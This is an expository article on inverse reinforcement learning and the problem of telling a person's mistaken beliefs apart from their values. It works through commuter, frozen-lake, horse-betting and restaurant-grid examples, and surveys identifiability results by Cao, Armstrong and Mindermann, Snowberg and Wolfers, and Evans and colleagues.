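# Inferring what people value by restricting the mistakes they can make: structured families of false beliefs

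## Why choices alone do not separate mistaken beliefs from values

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function describes what someone values by assigning a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. To infer values from choices, the analyst needs a model of how values lead to choices. That model has to include the person's beliefs, because people act on what they believe about the world. If the analyst gets the beliefs wrong, the inferred values can be wrong too.

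A commuter can drive to work by the motorway or by a coast road. The coast road takes 40 minutes. The motorway takes 30, but a jam adds another 40 on one morning in ten, so it averages 34. She takes the coast road on 73 per cent of mornings. She may like the sea, or she may be indifferent to it and wrongly believe that the motorway jams every other morning, which would bring its average to 50 minutes. Both explanations fit a record of her choices equally well, but someone who wanted to help her would leave her alone in the first case and show her the traffic records in the second.

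### Softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation

The usual formal setting has a list of states (situations a person can be in) and a list of actions. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the immediate reward of action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward once for every step it lies in the future. The world has its real dynamics, the probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The demonstrator, meaning the person, animal or simulated agent whose behaviour the analyst observes, has an internal dynamics model $\hat p(s'|s,a)$: what she believes those probabilities to be. Three equations connect all this to behaviour:

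$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}} = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

The first gives the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator thinks it will take her. The second gives the value of a state as a smoothed maximum over the actions available there. Substituting one into the other yields the soft Bellman equation, which defines values in terms of later values and has exactly one solution. The third is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice: she takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are likelier but never certain. The resulting table of probabilities, $\pi$, is her policy. (A further parameter can set how noisy the choices are. Fixing it at 1, as here, fixes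 the unit of reward.)

Economists and computer scientists arrived at these equations separately (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In the economists' version, the person always picks the best action but has passing tastes that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning version, she gets a bonus for randomising. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions predict the same choice probabilities when their units are suitably matched, so what follows does not depend on which version is true.

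Beliefs enter only through the sum in the first equation, where they are already added to the reward. Suppose each minute on the road lowers the commuter's reward by 0.1 units, the sea view adds $w$, and she thinks the chance of a jam is $q$. She then expects the coast road to give her $4q + w - 1$ more reward than the motorway. She takes the coast road on 73 per cent of mornings, which corresponds to a difference of 1, so her choices show only that $4q + w = 2$. Correct beliefs ($q = 0.1$) with a view worth 1.6 satisfy this equation, as do $q = 0.5$ with a view worth nothing and every combination on the line between them. These explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same behaviour, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

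### Potential shaping

Some of the ambiguity has nothing to do with mistakes. Suppose the analyst knows exactly what the demonstrator believes. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

This is potential shaping, and it does not change the policy. The new reward subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when the demonstrator sets off for state $s'$ and adds $\Phi(s')$ when she arrives one step later, so the two amounts cancel after discounting. Kang gives a short proof. Under the new reward, every $Q(s,a)$ rises by $\Phi(s)$. This satisfies the soft Bellman equation because the value of the next state rises by $\Phi(s')$, which, once discounted, cancels the term that the new reward subtracts. In the softmax formula, the factor $e^{\Phi(s)}$ then appears in both the numerator and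 the denominator, so it cancels.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that this is the whole of the ambiguity when the dynamics and the discount factor are fixed. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any values $v(s)$ at all for the states. Exactly one reward function produces that policy with those values:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

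*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, including continuous ones. In this setting, rewards can also take any value wherever the demonstrator's behaviour has zero probability of leading.

Setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives $r = \log \pi$, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. It fits any such policy perfectly and implies that the person does everything for its own sake.

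Any of these rewards would serve to predict the same person's choices in the same surroundings. But Rawat and Rust point out that equivalent rewards stop being equivalent when the transition probabilities change, and correcting a false belief is such a change. To work out what the commuter would choose if she knew the traffic figures, the analyst replaces $\hat p$ with $p$. Two reward functions that predict all the same choices while she is mistaken can then predict different ones.

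Econometricians usually fix the potential by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, this reward is the cost of a new engine. Kang describes this as a normalisation that rules out no preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions under new conditions, even though the model still fits the observed choices perfectly. Rawat and Rust's warning is the relevant one when the aim is to infer what someone values despite their mistakes.

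### Counting the unknowns

In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy lists four probabilities in each state. They sum to one, so the policy supplies three free numbers per state, or 30 in all. A reward function has 40, one for each action in each state. The missing 10 are the values of the potential, one per state, as Cao and colleagues note. The policy supplies all 30 only if the demonstrator is noisy in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that someone who always takes the best action reveals only which action that is, not how much worse the others are.

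If the beliefs are also unknown, the demonstrator has an unknown probability distribution over 10 next states for each of the 40 pairs of state and action. Each distribution has nine free numbers, so the beliefs add 360 unknowns. (Rawat and Rust's formula gives 400 for the beliefs alone, because it also counts the one probability in each distribution that the others determine.) The total is then 400 unknowns, which the analyst must infer from 30 numbers.

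The problem is in one way worse than the arithmetic suggests, because the formula of Cao and colleagues holds for any transition probabilities. For any set of beliefs, however deluded, some reward function therefore reproduces the policy exactly. The trivial reward $\log \pi$ does so for all of them at once, since the beliefs drop out of the equation when every $v(s)$ is zero. So if the reward is unconstrained, no pattern of choices can be evidence against any belief. Anchoring one action per state does not help, because the reward still has 30 unknowns, which use up all 30 numbers and leave none for even one belief parameter.

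Restricting beliefs is therefore not enough, and rewards must be restricted too. Suppose the reward depends on $d$ parameters, perhaps the weights a person puts on time, money and scenery, and the possible mistaken beliefs depend on $k$. Then $d + k$ must not exceed the number of quantities that the policy provides. States that the demonstrator never visits provide none, so the actual limit is often smaller than 30. The discount factor adds another unknown unless the analyst assumes its value, as economists often do, although under certain restrictions on rewards it can be determined from the data.

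The analyst needs at least as many observations as unknowns, but that is not enough. Suppose the analyst also watches the commuter drive home in the evening, on the same two roads with the same chance of a jam. This gives two observations for two unknowns, but both yield the same equation, $4q + w = 2$. If the commuter instead chooses between the coast road and an inland lane that takes just as long and never jams, the choice depends on $w$ alone, and the first equation then gives $q$. The analyst can recover every parameter only if each one changes behaviour in a way that no combination of the others can reproduce.

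The derivative matrix records how much each of the policy's free numbers changes when each parameter changes slightly, with one column per parameter. Its columns must be linearly independent, meaning that the matrix has full rank. *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2014) cites full rank as the classical sufficient condition for parametric models. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) gives the statistical version, which is that under mild regularity conditions the parameters are locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is invertible. The information matrix measures how sharply the data respond to each parameter.

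Parameters are identifiable when unlimited data of the given kind fix them uniquely under the stated assumptions. The rank condition guarantees this only within some neighbourhood of the true parameters, so a quite different pair of values and beliefs may fit equally well. For instance, if behaviour depends on the size of an error but not its direction, an overestimate and an equal underestimate both pass the rank test, and choices cannot distinguish them. In practice, a matrix can also have full rank but be close to losing it, and then small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the inferred values. Cao and colleagues raise this problem for their own method of recovering rewards.

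### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

All of this assumed softmax planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, where a planner is any function that maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and errors, including her false beliefs. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They also assume that the analyst knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so data is not limited.

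Their first theorem is that every policy $\pi$ is compatible with every reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function it is given and always return $\pi$. Behaviour therefore does not constrain the reward. They then use a result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, its shortfall under some candidate reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

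The natural reply is that these planners are absurd and that a preference for simple explanations would remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why it doesn't. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they consider three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
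- the same pair with both signs reversed, so that the planner seeks out the lowest reward and the person's own actions earn the lowest.

Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy with a small addition that applies the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, so all three are within a small constant of the minimum complexity. The same reasoning covers the most alarming rival, in which the person wants the exact opposite of what she seems to want and is systematically bad at getting it. Adding two minus signs to the sensible pair produces this one, so its program is barely longer.

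The argument against relying on simplicity is partly proven and partly conjectured. The proofs hold for programming languages in which the few operations involved are short to write, which seems a fair condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their support for this is qualitative. An account of human bias would have to contain many specific numbers (they ask why irrelevant figures seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine), and people disagree about what counts as irrational. Without the conjecture, it remains open whether simplicity favours the degenerate accounts. The sign-reversal result does not depend on the conjecture, and it is damaging enough, since a method that cannot tell a person's values from their negation is of no use to her.

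None of this shows that inferring values is hopeless, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not claim that it does. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a minimal set, together with enough data, will be sufficient. One such assumption is that a person plans by softmax and has beliefs that are wrong in one of a few specified ways. This rules out the planner that ignores rewards and the planner that tries to minimise them. It does not rule out the trivial reward $\log \pi$, which is a close variant of the second degenerate pair. Only a restriction on the reward function rules that out.

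### More data or a narrower assumption

One remedy is to collect separating data, which are extra observations chosen to distinguish mistaken beliefs from unusual values. Suppose the radio announces that the motorway is clear and the commuter believes it. Her use of the coast road falls to about 27 per cent if she took it only because she feared jams, but only to about 65 per cent if she has correct beliefs and likes the sea.

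The theory of such data is well developed for potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that a demonstrator's policies in two environments, or under two discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments or discount factors differ enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses which environments to pick when demonstrations are hard to obtain. But Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities on which the demonstrator acts in both environments. When the demonstrator's beliefs are unknown, a second 10-state environment adds 30 new numbers but up to 360 new unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise stress that their ambiguity, unlike the older ones, may remain however many environments the analyst observes.

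Data can therefore help separate beliefs from values when something fixes one of the two. The radio announcement fixes the belief. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, the reward is fixed because a server wants to win the game. The researchers could set a win at 1 and a loss at 0 and infer the players' beliefs from where they served, though they still had to restrict the form of those beliefs. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) recovers both beliefs and tastes from very rich records of choice under uncertainty, assuming that an outcome's value does not depend on which state of the world occurs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) leaves the two unseparated and works out which actions remain possible when behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world.

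The other remedy keeps the data as they are and restricts the mistakes. A belief family is the set of mistaken beliefs that the analyst allows, usually described by a few parameters. For example, the commuter might be right about every road except that she multiplies the chance of a jam by some constant. That leaves one unknown instead of 360. Economists typically assume rational expectations, $\hat p = p$, which is the extreme case of a family with no parameters. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption, and a family with one or two parameters relaxes it.

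Any belief family raises two questions. The first is whether the choices, together with any known rewards or extra observations the analyst still needs, identify the values and the error separately or only some mixture of them. The second is what happens to the inferred values if the family is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the beliefs that really produced the behaviour. How wrong the inferred values can then be is a question for separate theorems, but the commuter example already shows that the choices may not reveal the problem. If the analyst assumes that she knows the true frequency of jams, when in fact she expects one every other morning, the model still fits her 73 per cent exactly. The inferred values, however, include a love of the sea worth 1.6 units, or sixteen minutes of driving, which she does not have. A richer record might reveal the misspecification, since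 a model with $d + k$ parameters, where $d + k$ is well below 30, has fewer parameters than there are numbers to fit, and a wrong family may fail to match them all, although a more flexible reward function can compensate for more of the mistake.

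## A worked example: one belief parameter and a risky crossing

A walker comes to a frozen lake and can cross it or turn back. Turning back is worth 1 to her, falling through the ice is worth 0, and reaching the far side is worth an unknown amount $r$. She believes that the ice will hold with probability $q$, while the true probability is $p$. Crossing is therefore worth $qr$ to her in expectation, and softmax choice gives

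$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{cross})}{\Pr(\text{turn back})} = qr - 1.$$

The left-hand side is her log-odds of crossing. The analyst knows $p$, perhaps from drilling the ice, and has watched her long enough to know how often she crosses. The analyst wants to find $r$.

Suppose the ice holds nine times in ten and she crosses on 71 per cent of her visits, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.9. Then $qr = 1.9$, and her behaviour at this spot reveals nothing more. These pairs all fit:

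| Believed chance $q$ | Value of the far side $r$ |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 (correct) | 2.11 |
| 0.50 | 3.80 |
| 0.19 | 10.00 |

Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, the far side must be worth at least 1.9, with no upper limit. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the general version of this problem. If the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, then any belief that gives every state nonzero probability fits the same choices, once the analyst rescales the utilities to compensate.

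### Scaling every risk by one factor

At a second spot the ice holds half the time, and she crosses on 62 per cent of her visits. Her log-odds of crossing are 0.5, so $qr = 1.5$. The analyst now has two equations and three unknowns, which are her belief about each spot and $r$. The equations fix the ratio of the two beliefs at 1.9 to 1.5, or about 1.27. The true ratio is 1.8, so she must be wrong about at least one spot. But $r$ can still be anything from 1.9 upwards. A third spot would add one equation and one more unknown belief, so $r$ would still be undetermined.

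Family A is the assumption that she multiplies every risk by the same factor $k$:

$$q = 1 - k(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad qr = r - kr(1-p).$$

She judges every risk correctly if $k = 1$, and underestimates danger if $k$ is below 1. The two spots now give $r - 0.1kr = 1.9$ and $r - 0.5kr = 1.5$. Subtracting one from the other gives $kr = 1$, so $r = 2$ and $k = 0.5$. She thinks every risk is half its real size, so she puts the chance that the ice holds at 95 per cent at the first spot and 75 per cent at the second.

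The calculation also used two known rewards, which matter to different degrees. If falling in is worth $f$ instead of 0, her log-odds become $r - 1 - k(r-f)(1-p)$. At $p = 1$ this is $r - 1$ whatever $f$ is, so an analyst who misjudges $f$ will get $k$ wrong but still recover $r$ correctly. With $f = -2$, for instance, the same record gives $k = 0.25$ and still $r = 2$.

If family A is true, using it works better than assuming that she has no false beliefs. That assumption means $q = p$, and fitting the two log-odds by least squares then gives $r \approx 2.32$.

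### A walker who leans toward one half

Now let the far side be worth 2 as before, but let the walker make a different mistake. Family B pulls every probability toward one half:

$$q = 0.5 + m(p - 0.5), \qquad\text{with } m = 0.5 \text{ for this walker.}$$

She believes the ice has a 70 per cent chance of holding at the first spot, where the true chance is 90 per cent, and she correctly believes the chance is 50 per cent at the second. Her log-odds of crossing are 0.4 and 0, so she crosses on 60 per cent of her visits to the first spot and 50 per cent to the second.

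An analyst who assumes family A solves $r - 0.1kr = 1.4$ and $r - 0.5kr = 1.0$, and gets $k = 2/3$ and $r = 1.5$. The fit is exact, but the inferred $r$ is a quarter too low.

One might hope that a third or a tenth spot would expose the error, but none can. Under family A with these numbers, $qr = 1.5 - (1-p) = 0.5 + p$. Under family B with the true numbers, $qr = 2(0.25 + 0.5p) = 0.5 + p$. The two explanations agree at every level of risk:

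| True chance $p$ | She crosses | Believed chance, family A ($r = 1.5$) | Believed chance, family B ($r = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.0 | 38% | 0.33 | 0.25 |

In every row the belief under family A is four thirds of the belief under family B, and the reward is three quarters as large. More generally, a family B walker with pull $m$ (between 0 and 1) and reward $R$ behaves exactly like a family A walker with $k = 2m/(1+m)$ and $r = R(1+m)/2$. The conversion also works in reverse, which casts doubt on the earlier success. Family B fits the first record, with its log-odds of 0.9 and 0.5, equally well with $m = 1/3$ and a reward of 3, so that record gave no reason to prefer a reward of 2.

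Both families resemble accounts that people have proposed of real judgment. Family A resembles an explanation of racetrack betting from the 1980s and 1990s, in which gamblers dismiss a constant share of their losing bets, perhaps by blaming unusual conditions. Family B is close to the model in *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020), in which people estimate a probability by drawing a few examples from memory or imagination and then combining the result with a generic prior. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* gives the model's estimate as $(M+\beta)/(N+2\beta)$, where $N$ is the number of examples drawn, $M$ is the number of successes among them, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior. On average this is family B with $m = N/(N+2\beta)$. Two examples and $\beta = 1$ would give the walker's $m = 0.5$.

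Assuming correct beliefs leads to an error that the analyst can at least detect with enough data. With $q = p$, the first spot implies that $r$ is $1.4/0.9 \approx 1.56$ and the second that it is $1.0/0.5 = 2$. Fitting both spots by least squares on the log-odds gives about 1.66. This is closer to the true value than family A's 1.5, but the model predicts crossing rates of 62 and 46 per cent, while the real rates are 60 and 50. The analyst would need roughly 400 visits to each spot to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

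Assuming correct beliefs is not safer in general. Each spot implies a reward of $1 + 0.5/p$, which rises steeply as the ice gets worse. If the analyst had watched her only where the ice holds 10 or 20 per cent of the time, the same method would have given $r = 4$.

### Decisions that go wrong

Suppose somebody builds a bridge that never fails. A helper has to send the walker either across it or to a warm hut worth 1.7. The far side is worth 2 to her, so the bridge is better. A helper who has inferred $r = 1.5$ refuses the bridge and costs her 0.3. (The estimate of 1.66 leads to the same refusal, though it would have given the right answer for a hut worth 1.6.)

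If the walker's mistake extends to bridges, she would give the bridge a 75 per cent chance of holding, value it at $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, and lean toward the hut herself. Family A therefore predicts her own choice correctly. But inference with family A treats part of her excessive fear as a lack of interest in the far side, so the helper repeats her mistake on her behalf.

The two families also imply different corrections to her beliefs. At the first spot, the analyst using family A concludes that she is slightly overconfident, putting the chance at 93 per cent when it is 90. In fact she puts it at 70 per cent and is too cautious. If a ranger she trusts tells her the true figure, the analyst will predict that she crosses a little less often, on 59 per cent of visits, but she will actually cross on 69 per cent. The ranger's announcement therefore provides separating data, like the radio report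 in the commuter example.

### Identification through functional form

Family A is an example of what econometricians call identification by functional form. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, defines this as identification that holds when some function in the model has an assumed shape, and may fail without that assumption. His examples include a textbook problem in which price and quantity depend on both supply and demand. If both curves are straight lines and income shifts only demand, the analyst can recover the supply curve but not the demand curve. If the supply curve is quadratic instead, its curvature lets the analyst recover both curves without new data.

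The walker's case is similar, but it also includes an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some observed variable affects one part of a decision and not another. Here the condition of the ice affects her beliefs but not what the far side is worth. By watching her at many spots, the analyst can therefore trace $q$ as a function of $p$, up to a constant multiple. Because $r$ depends on that constant, the data don't determine $r$.

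Family A sets the scale by requiring $q = 1$ when $p = 1$, meaning she believes a safe crossing to be safe. At such a crossing her log-odds would be $r - 1$, so the analyst extends the line to $p = 1$ and reads off the reward. Family B sets the scale at the midpoint, by requiring her to be right about even chances. Each requirement is an anchor and carries the danger that Rawat and Rust describe for anchored rewards. In Family A, the reward comes entirely from what the formula implies about a crossing with no danger. This is easy to overlook because "she scales every risk by one factor" sounds like a claim about how she treats danger in general.

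Lewbel recommends combining functional form with other sources of identification and checking whether they agree, rather than relying on functional form alone. When a model has more equations than unknowns, the analyst can also test whether all the equations hold together. A third spot makes such a test possible here. If her beliefs curved, so that $qr$ did not lie on a straight line in $p$, family A would fail. But family B is also straight, so it passes the same test. To choose between the two, the analyst needs to know whether this walker trusts ice that is certain to hold, which can't be learned from the fit.

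### Two stretches of ice

Gamblers present the same puzzle on a much larger scale. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, studied 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on every favourite lost 5.5 per cent of the money staked, while betting on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61 per cent. Perhaps gamblers know the chances and enjoy risk. Or perhaps they care only about expected winnings and overestimate small chances. For simple bets on the winner, the two explanations are observationally equivalent, since the analyst can derive from the same odds either a utility function or a function that distorts probabilities. (To derive the distortion, Snowberg and Wolfers implicitly assume that people treat certainty as certain, which is family A's anchor again.)

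They separated the two explanations with compound bets, such as an exacta, which pays only if the gambler names the first two horses in order. If gamblers bet as they do because they misjudge chances, they multiply two distorted probabilities. If they do so because they love risk, they multiply two correct probabilities and apply their utility function to one large payout. These calculations give different odds, and misperception predicted the actual odds better. However, Snowberg and Wolfers note that the distortion could itself be a preference for certain kinds of gamble, in which case anyone inferring values would be wrong to treat it as a mistake.

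The same method works for the ice crossing. Suppose the walker must cross two stretches, one after the other, each of which holds nine times in ten, and that falling in on either is worth 0. Her log-odds of setting out are now $q^2r - 1$. She would set out on 58 per cent of visits with family A's numbers, and on slightly under 50 per cent with the true numbers. The analyst can also find $q$ without assuming a family, by dividing $q^2r$ by the $qr$ from a single stretch, which gives $q = 0.7$.

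This holds only if she judges each stretch separately and multiplies the chances, as Snowberg and Wolfers assume gamblers do. If she instead forms one impression of the whole trip, whose true chance of success is 0.81, and pulls that number toward one half, the double crossing is just one more value of $p$, and both families fit it equally well.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, uses another kind of extra data. He adds a second uncertain event, the proxy, in which the person has no stake once the original uncertainty is resolved. The analyst can then identify how likely the person thinks the proxy is in each state of the world, and Tsakas shows that this is enough to work out the person's beliefs about the states. He compares proxies to instrumental variables, which are also appealing because the analyst is free to look for a suitable one.

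### A biased learner and an unbiased double

The walker's beliefs were fixed. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a user who is still learning. She repeatedly picks one of several options, and option $i$ succeeds with a fixed probability $\mu_i$ that she does not know. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means that on each round she draws a random guess at every option's success rate from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. An observer sees which option she picks but not whether it succeeds.

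The user's perception is faulty. She registers a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a real failure as a success with probability $v$, whatever she already believes. She then updates by Bayes' rule on what she registered, unaware of the fault. From her point of view, option $i$ succeeds at the rate

$$\nu_i = u\mu_i + v(1-\mu_i).$$

This is a straight line in the true rate, and both of the walker's families have this form. Family A with $k = 2/3$ corresponds to $u = 1$ and $v = 1/3$, and the walker's real mistake corresponds to $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.25$. Someone who learned about ice through such a filter would eventually hold exactly these beliefs.

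Biechy and colleagues then imagine a second user with perfect perception, in a world where the real success rates are the $\nu_i$. If the two users start with the same prior beliefs and follow the same rule, they are equally likely to produce any given sequence of choices, however long the observer watches. In one of the paper's examples, a biased user with $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.15$ faces options that succeed at rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35. The corresponding user with perfect perception faces rates of 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36.

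The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. Before the first round, both users' records are empty. Suppose that after some round, each possible record has the same probability for both users. Given the same record, they hold the same beliefs, so they pick each option with the same probability. Whichever option $i$ they pick, both register a success with probability $\nu_i$, one because her perception is distorted and the other because that is the real rate. Each record that is one round longer therefore also has the same probability for both. Summing over the outcomes shows that each sequence of choices does too, which is the theorem. An observer who sees only the choices and starts with even odds on the two users will still have even odds after any number of rounds.

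Biechy and colleagues checked this with simulated users. Standard classifiers trained on the users' choices guessed the type correctly about half the time. In one of their cases, $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, so an option looks worse the more often it succeeds. This user comes to favour the worst option, yet her choices still exactly match those of a person who sees accurately in some other world.

The theorem depends on the observer not knowing that world. A simulated observer who could also see the real outcomes learned to tell the users apart. In the crossing example, the analyst knows the real risks but not the reward, so the error shows up in the inferred reward instead.

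The observer can gain some of the missing knowledge by intervening, picking one option and making it fail many times in a row. For this part of the paper, Biechy and colleagues switch to confirmation bias, in which the user always registers successes but is less likely to register a failure the more she already trusts the option. An unbiased user soon gives up on the failing option. A biased user who trusted it enough at the start probably keeps registering successes and keeps choosing it. The observer can therefore identify the user's type from her next choice with as small an error as he likes, provided that her initial trust is high enough for that level of error. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to identify the type correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with a guaranteed upper bound of 260.

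The method does not carry over neatly to the fixed filter of the first theorem. If $v = 0$, both users register every forced failure as a failure, so they remain indistinguishable. If $v$ is above 0, forced failures do distinguish them, but how well is an open question. Nobody has shown whether watching users for long enough, without forcing failures, could detect confirmation bias. All the evidence comes from simulations and language models. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away and that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice.

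Forced failures would not help the analyst at the lake. Breaking the ice on purpose sets $p = 0$, and the last row of the table above already covers that case. The walker who misjudges by family A and values the far side at 1.5 sets out on 38 per cent of visits, as does the walker who misjudges by family B and values it at 2.

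## Not knowing which places are open: the restaurant and food-truck studies

The walker at the lake misjudged a probability, but people often make a simpler mistake, such as setting out for a shop without knowing that it has closed. This kind of ignorance gives a compact family of beliefs, because each hidden fact needs only one number, the probability that the person assigns to it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) combined this family with a second weakness, the temptation of nearby pleasures, and asked how much a short walk through a few streets reveals about what someone likes.

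The streets form a grid with four places to eat: a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut store. The analyst knows the map and which places are really open, and watches someone walk to one of them.

### Ignorant, tempted or careless

Five components describe the diner:

- her utilities $U$, the value to her of eating at each place, part of it on arrival and part of it one step later;
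- a prior $p(s)$, the probability she gives at the outset to each combination $s$ of open and closed places;
- a type $Y$, which is non-discounting, naive or sophisticated;
- a constant $k$, which sets how steeply she discounts the future;
- a noise level $\alpha$, which multiplies the values in the softmax formula, so that 0 means random choice and a very large number means that she always takes the best action.

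The only facts she can be wrong about are which places are open. She knows the streets and the effect of every move, and she learns correctly from what she sees. After an observation $o$, her new belief follows Bayes' rule:

$$p(s|o) \propto p(s)\,p(o|s).$$

Seeing a locked door therefore corrects her mistake. Four places can be open or closed in 16 combinations, so an unrestricted prior has 15 free numbers. If she judges each place separately, the prior has four, and the examples below mostly depend on one of them.

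She discounts hyperbolically, meaning that an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. If both payments are moved 30 days later, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44 to her now, so she would rather wait for the larger one. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The constant discount factor $\gamma$ used earlier never produces such a reversal, because a 30-day delay shrinks the value of both payments by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting is a form of present bias, in which people give immediate rewards extra weight and abandon earlier plans.

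The discount curve does not determine what she does, because she also needs some expectation of how she will choose later. When she knows the state, her choices satisfy

$$C(a;s,d) \propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]}, \qquad \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action she expects to take next. (When she is unsure of the state, she averages over her belief.) A naive planner draws $a'$ from $C(s',d+1)$. She assumes that her later self will weigh things as she does now, from a distance. A sophisticated planner draws it from $C(s',0)$, which is how she will really choose when she gets there.

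To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose $k = 1$, a donut is worth 5, and the cafe is worth 10, ignoring noise and the effort of walking.

| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 5 | 0.83 |
| Farther donut store | 6 | 0.71 |
| Cafe, by the short route past the farther donut store | 8 | 1.11 |
| Cafe, by a long route that avoids it | 10 | 0.91 |

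The naive planner, whom Evans and colleagues call Alice, sets off for the cafe by the short route. At the door of the farther donut store, a donut is worth 5 to her and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth only 3.33, so she goes in. She ends up with a donut she could have had sooner at the nearer branch. Beth, the sophisticated planner, has the same tastes but knows the short route would end at the donut store, so she takes the long route, the best of her remaining options.

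### Beth's detour

The analyst has to work backwards from the path. Writing $\theta$ for all five components together, the posterior, meaning their probability once the analyst has seen the actions, is

$$P(\theta\,|\,a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T}\,|\,\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

For the prior $P(\theta)$, Evans and colleagues gave each component of $\theta$ an independent uniform distribution over a bounded range. They divided the continuous ranges into a grid and computed the exact posterior on that grid by enumeration, going through the possible combinations of values and calculating how likely the observed path is under each.

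Suppose someone walks Beth's long route to the Vegetarian Cafe, which passes the Noodle Shop. The Noodle Shop is closed, but the analyst doesn't know whether she knew that, so there are three possible explanations. She may have been avoiding the donuts. She may have been heading for noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. Or she may have wandered there by chance, since a low enough $\alpha$ makes any path possible. Chance is a weak explanation for such an orderly path, because random walking spreads its probability over so many other paths. Someone who chose each of ten steps at random from four directions would trace this exact route about once in a million walks.

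The noodle explanation has the same structure as the ice crossing. Leave temptation aside, and let noodles be worth $n$, the cafe $v$, and the extra walking $c$. If she gives the Noodle Shop a probability $q$ of being open, the detour gains her $n - v$ with probability $q$, so it is worth making when

$$q(n - v) > c.$$

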